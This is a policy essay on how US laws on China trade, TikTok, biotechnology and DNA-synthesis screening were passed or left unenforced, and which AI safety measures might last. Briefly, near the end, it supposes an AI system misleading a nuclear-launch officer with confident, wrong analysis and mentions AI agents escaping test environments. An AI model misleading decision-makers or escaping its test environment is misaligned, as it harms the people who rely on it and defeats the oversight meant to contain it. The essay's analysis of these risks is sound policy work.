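The president also protected his freedom to make deals. That spring, the Commerce Department had banned American companies from supplying ZTE, a Chinese telecommunications company that had violated sanctions. Trump lifted the ban in return for a $1 billion fine and other concessions. The Senate voted to restore the ban in its defense bill, but negotiators removed the provision, as they would remove GAIN AI seven years later. They kept a rule against federal agencies buying equipment from ZTE and Huawei. Congress later tried the same approach on Chinese biotech firms.

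The Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act of 2021 left officials much less freedom. American law had banned imports made with forced labor since 1930, but customs officers needed evidence about each product and could not inspect factories in Xinjiang, the Chinese region where the government was holding Uyghurs and other Muslims in camps. The new law presumes that anything made wholly or partly in Xinjiang involves forced labor unless the importer proves otherwise with "clear and convincing evidence".

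Nike and Coca-Cola were among the companies that lobbied on the Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act, but a company could hardly argue in public that it needed cotton from a region with labor camps. The House passed one version 428–1, and the Senate approved the final text without a recorded vote. The Congressional-Executive Commission on China, created in 2000 as a consolation to opponents of permanent normal trade relations with China, helped the bill pass. It investigated abuses in Xinjiang, and its leaders sponsored the bill.

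Customs began enforcing the law in June 2022 with a list of 20 companies whose goods it would stop wherever they were made. By January 2025 the list had grown to 144 companies, which suggests that the agency was applying the law, though it doesn't prove that officers catch most violations.

### The TikTok law

TikTok, the video app, had more than 170 million American users and a Chinese owner, ByteDance. Hawks feared that Beijing could obtain the users' data or influence what they saw, and critics of social media disliked the app for its effect on teenagers. TikTok's rivals also had a commercial reason to oppose it. Meta had paid a Republican consulting firm to turn the public against TikTok, according to a 2022 Washington Post investigation. This makes Meta an unusually good example of a "bootlegger", a group that backs a cause for commercial gain.

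The House voted 352–65 in March 2024 for a bill that required ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business or have the app banned. House leaders then attached a revised version to a foreign aid package, which passed the Senate 79–18 in April. If ByteDance had not sold by January 19, 2025, app stores and hosting companies would have to drop TikTok or face fines of up to $5,000 per user. TikTok had 170 million American users, so the fines could in theory reach $850 billion.

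Two days before the deadline, the Supreme Court upheld the law without dissent in *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025). But the Biden administration, which had three days left in office, said it would not enforce the law, according to Techdirt's *SCOTUS* (2025). On his first day back in office, Trump told the attorney general not to enforce it for 75 days.

Trump kept extending the delay, which lasted about a year. In *TikTok Deal Finalized 2026* (2026), Tokmakov counts five executive orders. The law allowed only one extension, of up to 90 days, and only if the president certified that a sale was well under way. The attorney general also wrote to Apple, Google and other companies, promising not to sue them for keeping TikTok available.

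Supporters of the law had no good way to make Trump enforce it. The law let only the attorney general sue, and since the Supreme Court's ruling in *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), courts have been very reluctant to review decisions not to enforce a law. Members of Congress could have held up Trump's nominees or cut a department's budget, but few Republicans wanted that fight, and members of both parties probably worried about taking the app away from so many voters.

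### What the delay bought

On January 22, 2026, ByteDance transferred TikTok's American operations to a new company. Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and MGX of Abu Dhabi together own 45 percent of it, according to Axios' *TikTok divestiture deal closes* (2026). ByteDance kept 19.9 percent, as Schulze reports in *TikTok finalizes deal to keep operating in US* (2026). The law required it to hold less than 20 percent, according to Bloomberg's *What the TikTok Deal Means for the App’s Future in US* (2026).

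Trump's defenders can say that his patience worked, since ByteDance gave up most of the business after refusing to sell for years, and nobody lost the app. The threat of a ban, like the threat of Jackson's amendment, may have achieved more than carrying it out would have.

Besides its ownership requirement, the law said that a sale must end any "operational relationship" with ByteDance, including cooperation on the algorithm that chooses videos. The new company plans to retrain the algorithm on American data, and Oracle oversees the storage of that data. But ByteDance's global TikTok business still runs e-commerce, advertising and marketing on the American app, ABC 17 News reported. It was up to Trump, who had arranged the sale, to decide whether it satisfied the law, and he declared that it did.

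In 2022 Congress passed Hawley's law banning TikTok on government devices. According to Techdirt's *bytedance*, government lawyers concluded in July 2026 that officials could use the app again, even though ByteDance still held a stake. Techdirt considered the campaign against TikTok a panic from the beginning, but it argues that a plain reading of Hawley's law forbids such use.

The House committee on China has scheduled a public session with TikTok for December 15, after the company withdrew from an earlier one, according to Kommersant's *The Information* (2026).

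### Keeping a law and applying it

How long a law stays on the books is a poor measure of whether it works. Congress never repealed the TikTok law and no court struck it down, so it formally survived the change of president in January 2025, but it went unenforced from the day it took effect. Jackson-Vanik remained law for decades after it had stopped doing Russia much economic harm.

| | Shared opponent | Rule | President's discretion | Cost to American business |
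|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Jackson-Vanik, 1974** | Soviet Union | Simple | Wide, through waivers | Small |
| **China trade fight, 2000** | China, though many saw a customer | Annual review covering many grievances | Wide, through waivers | Very large |
| **Technology controls, 2018** | China | Complicated | Wide | Moderate, after bargaining |
| **Uyghur law, 2021** | China | Simple | Narrow | Large for some importers |
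| **TikTok law, 2024** | ByteDance and Beijing | Simple | Narrow on paper, wide in practice | Small, and rivals gained |

A shared opponent brought each alliance together, but the coalition against permanent normal trade relations with China still lost in 2000. The cost to American business better explains which alliances won. Jackson's coalition threatened sales that companies only hoped to make, while the 2000 coalition threatened their access to what they saw as the most promising market in the world. The main exception is the Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act, which passed despite its real costs to importers because they had no respectable argument against it.

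A simple rule makes it easier for people with different motives to agree, because each side can explain it to its own supporters. The 2018 controls passed despite being complicated, but they were part of a defense bill and companies had helped shape the text. The TikTok law was simple, but that did not help get it enforced.

What happens after a law passes depends more on presidential discretion. The 1974 Jackson-Vanik amendment let presidents waive its trade restrictions, and they did so for almost every country that asked. The 2024 TikTok law allowed one short extension, but Trump granted several. Customs officers, by contrast, routinely block goods from Xinjiang, and a president would have to order them to stop. Five cases are too few to prove a rule, and the difference between how the TikTok and Xinjiang laws were enforced may also reflect TikTok's much greater popularity with voters.

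Everyone could see that the government wasn't enforcing the TikTok law, because the app was still on their phones. But if the Commerce Department quietly stopped investigating chip smuggling under the bills now before Congress, outsiders might not find out for years.

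## Biotech precedents: gene splicing, cloning and dangerous pathogens

The outcomes of the fights over Jackson-Vanik and TikTok depended largely on what presidents did with a law after Congress passed it. In biotechnology, Congress has more often failed to pass a law. Almost every member has opposed cloning babies since the 1990s, for example, but no federal law forbids it because members could not agree about cloning embryos for research. Without laws, the government has usually controlled risky biology by attaching conditions to research grants.

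### From Asilomar to Cambridge

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to cut a piece of DNA out of one organism and splice it into another, usually a bacterium that would copy it. They called the result recombinant DNA. Some of them worried that a bacterium carrying genes from a tumor virus might escape and infect people, so in 1974 a group of leading researchers asked their colleagues to postpone the riskiest experiments. In February 1975, about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference center in California and agreed to resume most of the work under safety rules. They planned to use strains of the gut bacterium *E. coli* that had been disabled so they could not survive outside a test tube.

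The scientists thought they had reassured the public, but according to Time's *Doomsday*, newspapers that had barely covered the subject ran scare headlines, and Senator Edward Kennedy of Massachusetts held hearings two months later. One critic compared the scientists to arsonists forming their own fire brigade. Safety groups now make a similar complaint about AI companies that set their own risk thresholds.

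In 1976 the dispute reached Cambridge, Massachusetts, where Harvard wanted to run experiments that required the second-highest of four safety levels. Mayor Alfred Vellucci, who enjoyed fighting the university, warned that "something could crawl out of the laboratory, such as a Frankenstein". At the city council's request, Harvard and MIT paused these experiments while a board of eight citizens studied them. In February 1977 the council overrode Vellucci and let the work resume under rules only slightly stricter than the federal ones, Time reported.

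The citizens ended up close to the experts' position. The pause lasted only about seven months, partly because the council had tied it to a study that would end. The data center moratorium that Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez propose would instead last until Congress passed a sweeping AI law.

### Conditions on funding instead of a law

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, released its guidelines on recombinant DNA on June 23, 1976. They set a level of precautions for each kind of experiment and banned a few experiments. Scientists who broke the rules risked losing their grants, and so did their universities.

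The NIH safety requirements did not cover private companies. Kennedy had proposed a commission to study scientific breakthroughs in 1975, with two Republican cosponsors, but the bill failed, according to *Germ Line Gene Editing*. His much tougher 1977 bill would have created a federal commission to license laboratories, send inspectors and fine violators up to $10,000 a day. Reason's *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain* criticized these provisions at the time. A House subcommittee considered a milder two-year measure to extend the NIH requirements to private work, which Zimmerman explained to its members in *The Recombinant DNA Act*.

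Kennedy and the House also disagreed about preemption. He wanted to let local governments set stricter rules, as Cambridge had done, while the main House bill contained a strong federal override. The Harvard Crimson's *Red Tape and DNA* reported that Harley Staggers, the chairman of the full committee, had asked a Harvard lobbyist to draft a version of the bill. Staff said the lobbyist's version contained errors, and Paul Rogers, the subcommittee chairman, persuaded Staggers to accept another. Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech's 1st "Asilomar Moment"* (2015) blames the House bill's failure partly on animosity between the two chairmen.

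Scientists lobbied hard against the bills. In the summer of 1977, biologists persuaded Governor Hugh Carey of New York to veto a restrictive bill that the state legislature had passed, as a threat to academic freedom. Scientists also had new evidence from a meeting that June in Falmouth, Massachusetts, where specialists in infectious disease concluded that the weakened laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to cause an epidemic, whatever genes researchers put into it. Kennedy postponed action on his bill in September, and by the end of 1978 Congress had given up on legislation.

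NIH relaxed its guidelines that December. Its director, Donald Fredrickson, recalls in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that a celebratory joke telegram, supposedly from the Vatican, read "Habemus regimen recombinatum".

The guidelines worked without a statute because most gene-splicing researchers depended on federal money and because other parts of the government cooperated. Johnson (1982), in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, told Congress that other federal funders had adopted the rules and most companies had chosen to comply. But these companies were under some pressure. The National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* notes that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and other agencies used their regulatory powers to support the guidelines, and drug companies had strong reason not to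 annoy the FDA.

Grant conditions also let NIH loosen its rules when estimates of the risk fell, without asking Congress. But gene splicing turned out to be much safer than feared, so the episode doesn't show whether voluntary compliance would have contained a real danger. Grant conditions also suit AI poorly, because the leading companies don't depend on federal grants.

### The cloning deadlock

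After Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly the cloned sheep in 1997, politicians of both parties wanted to ban human cloning. To make a clone, a scientist moves the nucleus of an ordinary cell into an egg whose nucleus has been removed. The egg can then develop into an embryo. A doctor could try to start a pregnancy with the embryo, or a researcher could take stem cells from it, destroying it in the process.

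Representative Dave Weldon, a Florida Republican, wanted to ban the creation of cloned human embryos for any purpose. Anti-abortion conservatives supported him because they considered a cloned embryo a human life. Some critics of biotechnology on the left supported the ban for other reasons. Feminist health advocates worried that researchers would need eggs from thousands of women, who would have to take risky drugs to provide them. Jeremy Rifkin, an activist who had fought gene splicing in the 1970s, feared that companies would turn human reproduction into an industry.

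Weldon and his Senate ally, Sam Brownback of Kansas, also argued in their bill that a ban on cloned babies would be nearly impossible to enforce if laboratories were full of cloned embryos, because transferring an embryo is simple and happens in private between doctor and patient (quoted in BioCentury's *Broad anti-cloning bill introduced*).

James Greenwood, a Pennsylvania Republican, offered the House a narrower bill. According to the Center for Genetics and Society, a group critical of human genetic engineering, it would have banned cloning babies for ten years but allowed researchers to clone embryos if they notified the government and promised not to start a pregnancy. On July 31, 2001, the House rejected Greenwood's bill 249–178 and passed Weldon's 265–162. Beliefnet's *House Votes to Ban Human Cloning* (2001) counts 200 Republicans, 63 Democrats and two independents, one of them Bernie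 Sanders, in favor of Weldon's bill.

The votes for the two bills add up to 443, but only 427 members voted each time, so at least a handful supported both. They presumably preferred any ban to none, but most members did not support both bills. The House passed a full ban again in February 2003, by 241–155, and the Senate never voted on either of the full bans.

In the Senate, Kennedy and Dianne Feinstein of California supported a narrow ban, as did Orrin Hatch, a Utah Republican who opposed abortion but hoped that research on cloned embryos would lead to cures. Many other opponents of abortion considered a narrow ban worse than no law, because it would have let scientists create embryos but made it a crime to let them be born. Patients' groups and scientists preferred no law to a full ban, which could have sent researchers to prison for ten years.

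Suppose 50 senators want the full ban, 45 want the narrow one, and 5 will vote for either. The full ban gets 55 votes and the narrow one gets 50, so both fall short of the 60 needed to end debate, even though all 100 senators oppose cloning babies. Compromise would be difficult because the two sides disagree about whether an embryo is a person, and neither could easily concede part of its position.

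### Two riders that lasted

Congress has been able to agree on what the government itself may pay for. Since 1996, the Dickey-Wicker amendment has barred the health department from funding the creation of human embryos for research, or research that destroys them. Roger Wicker, who co-wrote the amendment as a House member, now chairs the Senate Armed Services Committee. Congress has to renew the rider each year and has done so under presidents of both parties.

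The rider lasted partly because it left private research alone. In 1999 the department's lawyers also concluded that the government could fund stem cell research as long as someone else had paid to destroy the embryo. Opponents challenged this reading in court, and a judge briefly stopped the funding in 2010, but an appeals court allowed it to continue. Both sides could accept the result because opponents of embryo research kept taxpayers' money out of the part they found most offensive, and scientists could still use the cells.

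A second rider, enacted in December 2015, bars the FDA from considering any application for a trial in which researchers would create or modify an embryo to carry heritable genetic changes. Such trials are illegal without the agency's permission, so the rider effectively bans gene-edited babies. It doesn't affect experiments on embryos that stay in the laboratory.

This rider also blocks a treatment for women who carry diseases in their mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy. Doctors in Britain can help these women have healthy children by using mitochondria from a donor's egg. In 2019 a House subcommittee dropped the rider from a spending bill, but the full committee soon put it back. A Chinese scientist had announced the first gene-edited babies months earlier, and the affected families were too few to have much influence.

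Annual renewal can protect a provision that few people want to fight about. Negotiators normally start from last year's text, so opponents have to persuade them to remove the rider, and a president who objects would have to veto a bill that funds several agencies. The proposed 18-month ban on selling Blackwell chips to China would lack this protection, because the defense bill doesn't make an agency's annual funding conditional on the ban continuing.

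### The ban on dangerous pathogen research

For years before COVID-19, some people had worried about "gain-of-function" experiments, in which researchers make viruses more dangerous in order to learn, for example, which bird flu strains might start to spread among people. They gained allies on the populist right after the pandemic began, as many there came to believe that a laboratory in Wuhan, China, had caused it and blamed American health officials for funding research at the lab.

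On May 5, 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14292, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), to end federal funding of dangerous gain-of-function research. The White House's fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Achieves Improved Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), stated that laboratory accidents had "likely caused" COVID-19. Fierce Biotech's *Trump's new executive order targets gain-of-function research, citing unsupported 'lab leak' theory* disputed that claim, and American intelligence agencies have disagreed about it. But someone who thinks the virus came from an animal market can still want stricter rules, since the next pandemic virus could come from a laboratory.

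Trump's order displaced a Biden policy one day before it would have taken effect, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. Officials had 120 days to write a replacement but took more than fourteen months, leaving universities that had prepared for the Biden policy waiting for new rules.

The replacement, the U.S. government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), is dated July 20, 2026. The NIH director, Jay Bhattacharya, called it the first explicit prohibition on such research (NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026)). It applies when an experiment meets both parts of a definition:

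- It aims to produce, produces or has a substantial risk of producing one of seven results, such as making a germ spread more easily, resist treatment or infect new species.
- It could have "significant negative societal consequences".

If it is unclear whether an experiment meets the definition, an independent body reviews it, normally within 90 days, before an agency can fund it. A researcher who unexpectedly creates something dangerous has to stop and report it within 24 hours. Violators can lose their grants and become ineligible for new ones for up to five years.

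The second part of the definition gives officials a lot of discretion. In Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026), infectious disease experts said that restricting carefully regulated work could leave the country less prepared for outbreaks. The policy exempts the development of essential medical products, but scientists often can't tell in advance which experiments will lead to a vaccine, so officials will have to settle the dispute over neighboring uses case by case.

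Like the NIH guidelines of 1976, the policy relies on federal money. It covers some private work, because institutions with federal life science grants must also report risky research that others pay for. A company that takes no federal money is only "strongly encouraged" to follow the rules. According to a footnote, stopping all such research would require a statute.

The policy also exempts purely computational work unless it involves a foreign entity of concern. A scientist may use AI to design a new virus, and the ban applies only when a proposal includes plans to make it. *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (Nextgov, 2026) reported that an interagency group will monitor the overlap between AI and biology. The exemption puts much of the burden on the companies that turn designs into physical DNA.

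### Screening orders for DNA

Laboratories order custom DNA online. Suppliers that screen orders compare each requested sequence with those of dangerous pathogens and check that the customer is legitimate. This makes it harder to build a biological weapon, but vaccine developers who pass the checks can still get the same material for research.

DNA suppliers started screening orders voluntarily, partly because they feared worse laws. In 2004 Congress made it a crime, punishable by at least 25 years in prison, to make or acquire the smallpox virus without permission. The law's definition of smallpox covered any virus that shared 85 percent of its genetic sequence, which arguably included the virus used in the smallpox vaccine. Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026), in *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*, report that DNA makers worried about committing a serious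 felony by filling an ordinary order. In 2006, seven companies formed a consortium to promote screening and lobby for sensible rules.

That June, a reporter for *The Guardian* used an invented company name to order a harmless fragment of smallpox DNA, 78 of the genome's roughly 185,000 letters. Short sequences are harder to screen because they match many harmless organisms by chance, and a person has to check each alarm. A Biden administration framework would at first have screened only sequences of 200 letters or more, so it would have missed the reporter's order. The threshold was to drop to 50 later, according to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*.

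The Trump administration issued its own policy on November 5, 2026, fifteen months late. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that federally funded researchers will have to buy from certified suppliers, which must screen every order of at least 50 letters and keep records for eight years. Machines that print DNA inside a laboratory will be allowed to run only jobs that an approved screening system has authorized. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

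*Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* estimates that about three-quarters of American customers for synthetic DNA are federally funded, so a condition on federal funding could change the market even without a law. But someone planning an attack would buy from a supplier that serves only private customers. That gap matters more than it did for gene splicing, because the aim is to stop a few malicious people rather than to make most scientists careful.

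Three bills were before Congress in early December:

| Bill | Sponsors | What it would do | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| S. 3741 | Tom Cotton, Republican of Arkansas; Amy Klobuchar, Democrat of Minnesota | Require suppliers to screen orders and customers | In the Senate Commerce Committee since January |
| H.R. 10197 | Members of both parties | Set security rules for DNA synthesis | In the House Energy and Commerce Committee since August |
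| H.R. 3029 | Andrea Salinas, Democrat of Oregon; Rich McCormick, Republican of Georgia | Develop voluntary standards | Passed the House in July; in the Senate Commerce Committee |

The bill that has advanced furthest would require the least, and the House Science Committee promotes it as biosecurity "without regulation" in *H.R. 3029, the Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act*. The committee also unanimously advanced a bill for an AI testing center on similar terms. According to *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026), Cotton and Klobuchar's bill is the first bipartisan one to require screening by private suppliers. Cotton is one of the Senate's leading China hawks, and Klobuchar helped negotiate the AI safety bill that stalled in September.

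Outside Congress, the coalition is broad. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed an open letter from June, published as FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), as did a former Navy secretary and executives of companies that make DNA. Other signers include Tristan Harris, a prominent critic of technology companies; scientists who work on viruses; and Richard Ebright and Bryce Nickels, who helped found a group that campaigns against risky virus research. According to the letter, supporting screening "does not depend on any particular view of AI".

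Some of the signatories would profit from a mandate, because responsible suppliers already pay for screening and it would raise costs for competitors that don't. Mehta and Hopkins warn that big suppliers could use the rules to shut out small ones, and suggest public standards and independent screening services to prevent this. They also warn that lists of known pathogens may miss dangerous sequences that AI has disguised. They are probably right that no mandate has passed because Congress passes few laws of any kind and committees fight over who controls them.

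### The BIOSECURE Act

National security hawks got a biotechnology law before biosecurity experts did. The BIOSECURE Act keeps federal money away from Chinese biotechnology companies that the government considers a security risk. It restricts grants and bars agencies from contracting with a company that uses these companies' equipment or services to do the contracted work, according to Baker McKenzie's *The BIOSECURE Act Becomes Law* (2026).

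The House passed an early version of the BIOSECURE Act in September 2024 by 306–81, but the bill failed in the Senate and didn't make it into that year's defense bill. It named five Chinese companies, and critics objected that Congress was punishing them without a hearing. The sponsors then removed the names. The law instead covers companies on a Pentagon list of Chinese military companies and lets the White House budget office designate others, according to Sidley's *BIOSECURE Act Included in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2025). Morrison Foerster's *BIOSECURE Act Update* (2025) describes other changes that favored industry. Trump signed the act in December 2025 as one section of the defense bill.

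It has not yet faced a serious test. Mondaq's *BIOSECURE Act* notes that the budget office must publish its first list by December 18, 2026. The office could satisfy the law with a short list. Senators Pete Ricketts and Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, already want more. In August, they introduced a bill against "offshoring" the biotechnology industry to China, according to Bergeson's *Bipartisan Senate Bill Would Prevent “Offshoring Biotech Industry to Communist China”* (2026).

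The act does nothing to make American laboratories safer, just as the chip bills don't require American companies to test their models. The act may even complicate safety work. BGI, one of the five companies named in the early version, belongs to the international consortium of DNA suppliers that screen their orders. If American and Chinese companies stop dealing with each other, they may also stop warning each other about suspicious customers.

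### Drawing the line around the worst case

Agreement about preventing a catastrophe becomes law most easily when the rule leaves ordinary work alone. DNA screening does this by checking orders instead of forbidding a field of research. A cloning ban could not avoid restricting research, because cloning for research and cloning to produce a baby begin with the same kind of embryo. A rule that blocks a useful treatment can still survive if the people who need the treatment have few allies, as the gene-editing rider shows.

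Mandatory testing of AI models is closer to screening, since a company can still sell a model that passes. Casar's proposed ban on recursive self-improvement is closer to the cloning bills, because engineers use the same AI tools for ordinary coding and for automated research. Supporters of the ban would be tempted to argue, as Weldon did, that only a broad ban can be enforced.

But AI skeptics have more room to compromise than opponents of embryo research had. A law that required testing models only for their ability to help make bioweapons would disappoint someone who fears job losses, but it wouldn't violate their principles. Skeptics would have a reason to prefer no law if the bill also stopped states from going further, as the stalled Senate draft would have done.

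## Which safety measures could last

Congress can repeal or underfund a safety law, and a president can ignore it. Political scientists have studied what happens to laws after they pass, and their work helps in judging which AI measures would still matter in ten years.

### Why some laws survive

Federal programs end more often than most people think. Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell studied all 2,059 federal programs established between 1971 and 2003 and found high rates of cuts, changes and terminations. These rates rose when Congress changed hands, according to UChicago News' *Harris School professors study the lifespan of legislation*. The political scientist Eric Patashnik, describing their work to the Niskanen Center, put the chance that a program ends or changes form at 4 to 5 percent in each of its first ten years. At that rate, 34 to 40 percent of programs would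 end or change within a decade.

"Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law" (2008), by Forrest Maltzman and Charles Shipan, tracked major laws until Congress first amended them and found that laws enacted under divided government tended to be amended sooner. Any AI law that passes in 2027 or 2028 will come from divided government. But amendment isn't always failure, since Congress amended the Clean Air Act of 1970 several times and often made it stronger.

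Patashnik's *Reforms at Risk* (2008) compares reforms that lasted with reforms that eroded. In 1978 Congress decided to end federal control of airline fares and routes, and it later closed the agency that had set them. New airlines started up and old ones reorganized their networks, so by the mid-1980s few companies could easily go back. The tax reform of 1986, which closed loopholes in return for lower rates, eroded even though the Senate first passed it 97–3. The industries that had wanted the loopholes kept their lobbyists, and Congress kept its power to create new ones. By 1993 Congress had also raised the top rate from 28 to 39.6 percent. The large majority did not protect the reform, because hardly anyone had organized a business or an agency around it.

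Sponsors sometimes weaken a law to pass it. Scheffler (2024), a legal scholar, calls this an "enactment-entrenchment tradeoff" and uses it to explain why so many parts of the Affordable Care Act of 2010 have disappeared, some before they took effect. For example, Congress scheduled the act's tax on expensive employer health plans to start eight years after the law passed, postponed it twice, and repealed it before anyone had paid. The sponsors of the proposed Blackwell chip ban made a similar trade when they cut its term to 18 months.

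The economist Zach Freitas-Groff is more optimistic about the value of a victory. For "Persistence in Policy" he collected more than 800 state policies that voters had narrowly approved or rejected in referendums since 1900. Luck largely decides a very close vote, so the proposals that barely passed should otherwise resemble those that barely failed. Passing raised the chance that a policy was in force 20, 40 or even 100 years later by more than 40 percentage points. He found similar persistence in acts of Congress and of state legislatures.

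Many proposals that lose narrowly, then, do not pass a few years later. After a century, the effect was about a quarter smaller for proposals with more than 55 percent support, because those are more likely to pass eventually anyway. It was also smaller for policies that affected many people directly or got a lot of news coverage. Both exceptions probably apply to AI rules, which are popular and constantly in the news.

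Freitas-Groff's results conflict less with the high death rate of federal programs than they seem to. Berry and his colleagues counted changes to programs as well as deaths, while Freitas-Groff counted a policy as alive if some version of it remained. Programs also need money every year, which bans usually don't. Haselswerdt (2014) points out in *The Lifespan of a Tax Break* that a later Congress can leave a program "underfunded or defunded" without repealing it. Losing funding is a bigger danger for a government testing center than for a rule against selling chips.

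### Five tests

This research and the precedents suggest five tests for whether an AI safety measure could last. The tests are a matter of judgment, because nobody has checked them against a large number of laws.

1. Each camp gets something it wants from the same text, as supporters and opponents of nuclear testing did in 1963.
2. The scope is narrow enough to survive drafting. The cloning bills failed here.
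3. The measure does not depend on one president's goodwill. The TikTok law did.
4. Some agency, industry or group of voters will defend it. Airline deregulation had the new airlines, while tax reform had almost nobody.
5. The armed forces accept it or are exempt, as Navy reactors are exempt from civilian licensing.

| Measure | Both camps gain | Narrow scope | President-proof | Has defenders | Military |
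|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip controls | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Accepts |
| Testing of frontier models | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Needs an exemption |
| Incident reports and whistleblower protection | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Partly | Needs an exemption |
| Security for model weights | Yes | Mostly | Partly | Yes | Accepts |
| Gene-synthesis screening | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Accepts |
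| Limits on chatbots for children | Partly | Partly | Mostly | Yes | Unaffected |
| Data center cost rules | Partly | Yes | Yes, in the states | Yes | Mostly unaffected |
| Human control of nuclear launch | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | Accepts |
| A wait before stronger models build the next | Partly | No | No | Partly | Needs an exemption |
| A superintelligence ban | No | No | No | Partly | Would resist |

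Failing one test can be enough to keep a safety measure from lasting, so counting the tests it passes would be misleading. The TikTok law had a shared opponent, a simple rule and the military's support, and it still went unenforced.

The next table gives the politics of each measure as of early December 2026.

| Measure | Status | Likely partners | Chief opponent | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
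| Chip controls | In the agreed defense bill, not yet law | China hawks, Warren | Nvidia | Technology controls of 2018 |
| Testing | Voluntary; binding bills stalled | Hawley, Blumenthal, some hawks | Sacks | Reactor licensing |
| Incident reports, whistleblowers | Some state laws; federal bills proposed | Hawley, Klobuchar, AI company employees | Companies that prefer secrecy | Aviation's near-miss reports |
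| Weight security | Rules for Pentagon suppliers only | Hawks, safety advocates | Developers of open-weight models | Security rules for defense contractors |
| Gene-synthesis screening | Funding condition issued; mandate in committee | Cotton, Klobuchar, DNA suppliers | No organized one | NIH guidelines of 1976 |
| Children's chatbots | House and Senate disagree | Hawley, Blumenthal, family groups | Technology companies | Two internet laws of 1998 |
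| Data center costs | State rules; House bill passed | Populists, mainstream Republicans | Data center operators | California's reactor moratorium |
| Nuclear launch | A statement of policy | Almost everyone | Officials who want flexibility | Coded locks on bombs |
| Required wait | Proposed by Amodei | Safety advocates, some AI companies | Sacks and hawks who favor speed | Gene-splicing pause of 1974 |
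| Superintelligence ban | Introduced in September | Progressives, some religious populists | AI companies, most hawks | Cloning bills |

### Measures that hawks already want

The chip bills are the closest to becoming law. Their main weakness is the 18-month limit, which would bring the ban up for renewal in the middle of a presidential campaign. Supporters could copy the Uyghur forced labor law's presumption that a shipment is illegal, so that the ban would stay in place if officials did nothing.

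Gene-synthesis screening depends on the president's goodwill for now, because it rests on funding conditions that the next administration could withdraw, but it does well on every other test. Cotton and Klobuchar's bill would remove that dependence. Suppliers that already screen would probably defend the requirement, so screening is more like airline deregulation than tax reform.

A third measure would protect model weights from theft, since anyone who copies the weights has the model. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo and colleagues at the research organization RAND, lists 38 ways to steal them and describes five levels of protection, the highest meant to stop the most capable governments. Hawks want this protection because a lead over China is worth little if Chinese spies can copy the models, while safety advocates want it because a stolen model has no responsible owner.

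Companies have their own reasons to guard their model weights, but security takes time they could spend competing. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that Anthropic delayed training its next model from November to January, partly to improve security. A less cautious competitor could have used those weeks to catch up, so even a careful company benefits from a rule that binds everyone.

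The defense law of December 2025 required the Pentagon to develop security standards for the AI it buys. Contract terms suit hawks, but they cover only companies that sell to the military. The Pentagon cut off Anthropic two months after the law, so a rule in its contracts would have stopped covering one of the leading developers. A general law would also have to deal with open-weight models. If it required every developer to keep weights secret, it would ban open release, and the companies that publish their models would fight it.

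### Keeping people in charge of nuclear weapons

Hardly anyone in Washington wants a computer to decide on a nuclear launch. In 2023 Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts, Representative Ted Lieu, the Colorado Republican Ken Buck and others proposed banning federal spending on any system that could launch a nuclear weapon without meaningful human control. The defense law of December 2024 has a softer version, which states as policy that AI should not compromise the principle that people must act to carry out a president's nuclear orders.

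In 1960, members of Congress's atomic energy committee toured NATO bases and were alarmed at how lightly some American nuclear bombs were guarded. In 1962, President Kennedy ordered coded locks for the weapons in Europe. Some officers feared that the locks would fail in a war, but the locks spread through the arsenal because hawks could keep bombs near the front and people worried about control didn't have to trust every soldier who guarded them.

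A ban on automated launch could pass just as easily, but it would address a less likely danger than AI misleading the people who decide whether to launch. In September 1983 Soviet satellites reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged the report a false alarm, partly because a real attack would have involved far more missiles. Under the ban, a person like Petrov would still make the decision, but an AI system could give him a confident and mistaken analysis, and he might have only minutes to question it. A more useful law would also cover warning systems. The Pentagon would probably resist, because it wants to use AI for that kind of analysis. Secrecy would also make it hard for outsiders to tell whether a president was obeying the law.

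### Reports from inside the companies

On December 1, 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people aboard. Weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA. Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential reports of such near misses. Pilots who report their own honest mistakes get some protection from penalties, and NASA, unlike the aviation regulator, has no power to punish them.

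AI companies are in United's position, because one may discover that its agents can escape a certain kind of test environment while its rivals still use that kind. California, New York and Illinois have enacted incident-reporting rules for frontier models, as AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes. Companies have 15 days to report a critical incident in California and 72 hours in New York. The Super Intelligence Force is supposed to build a federal system, which a president could close with a signature.

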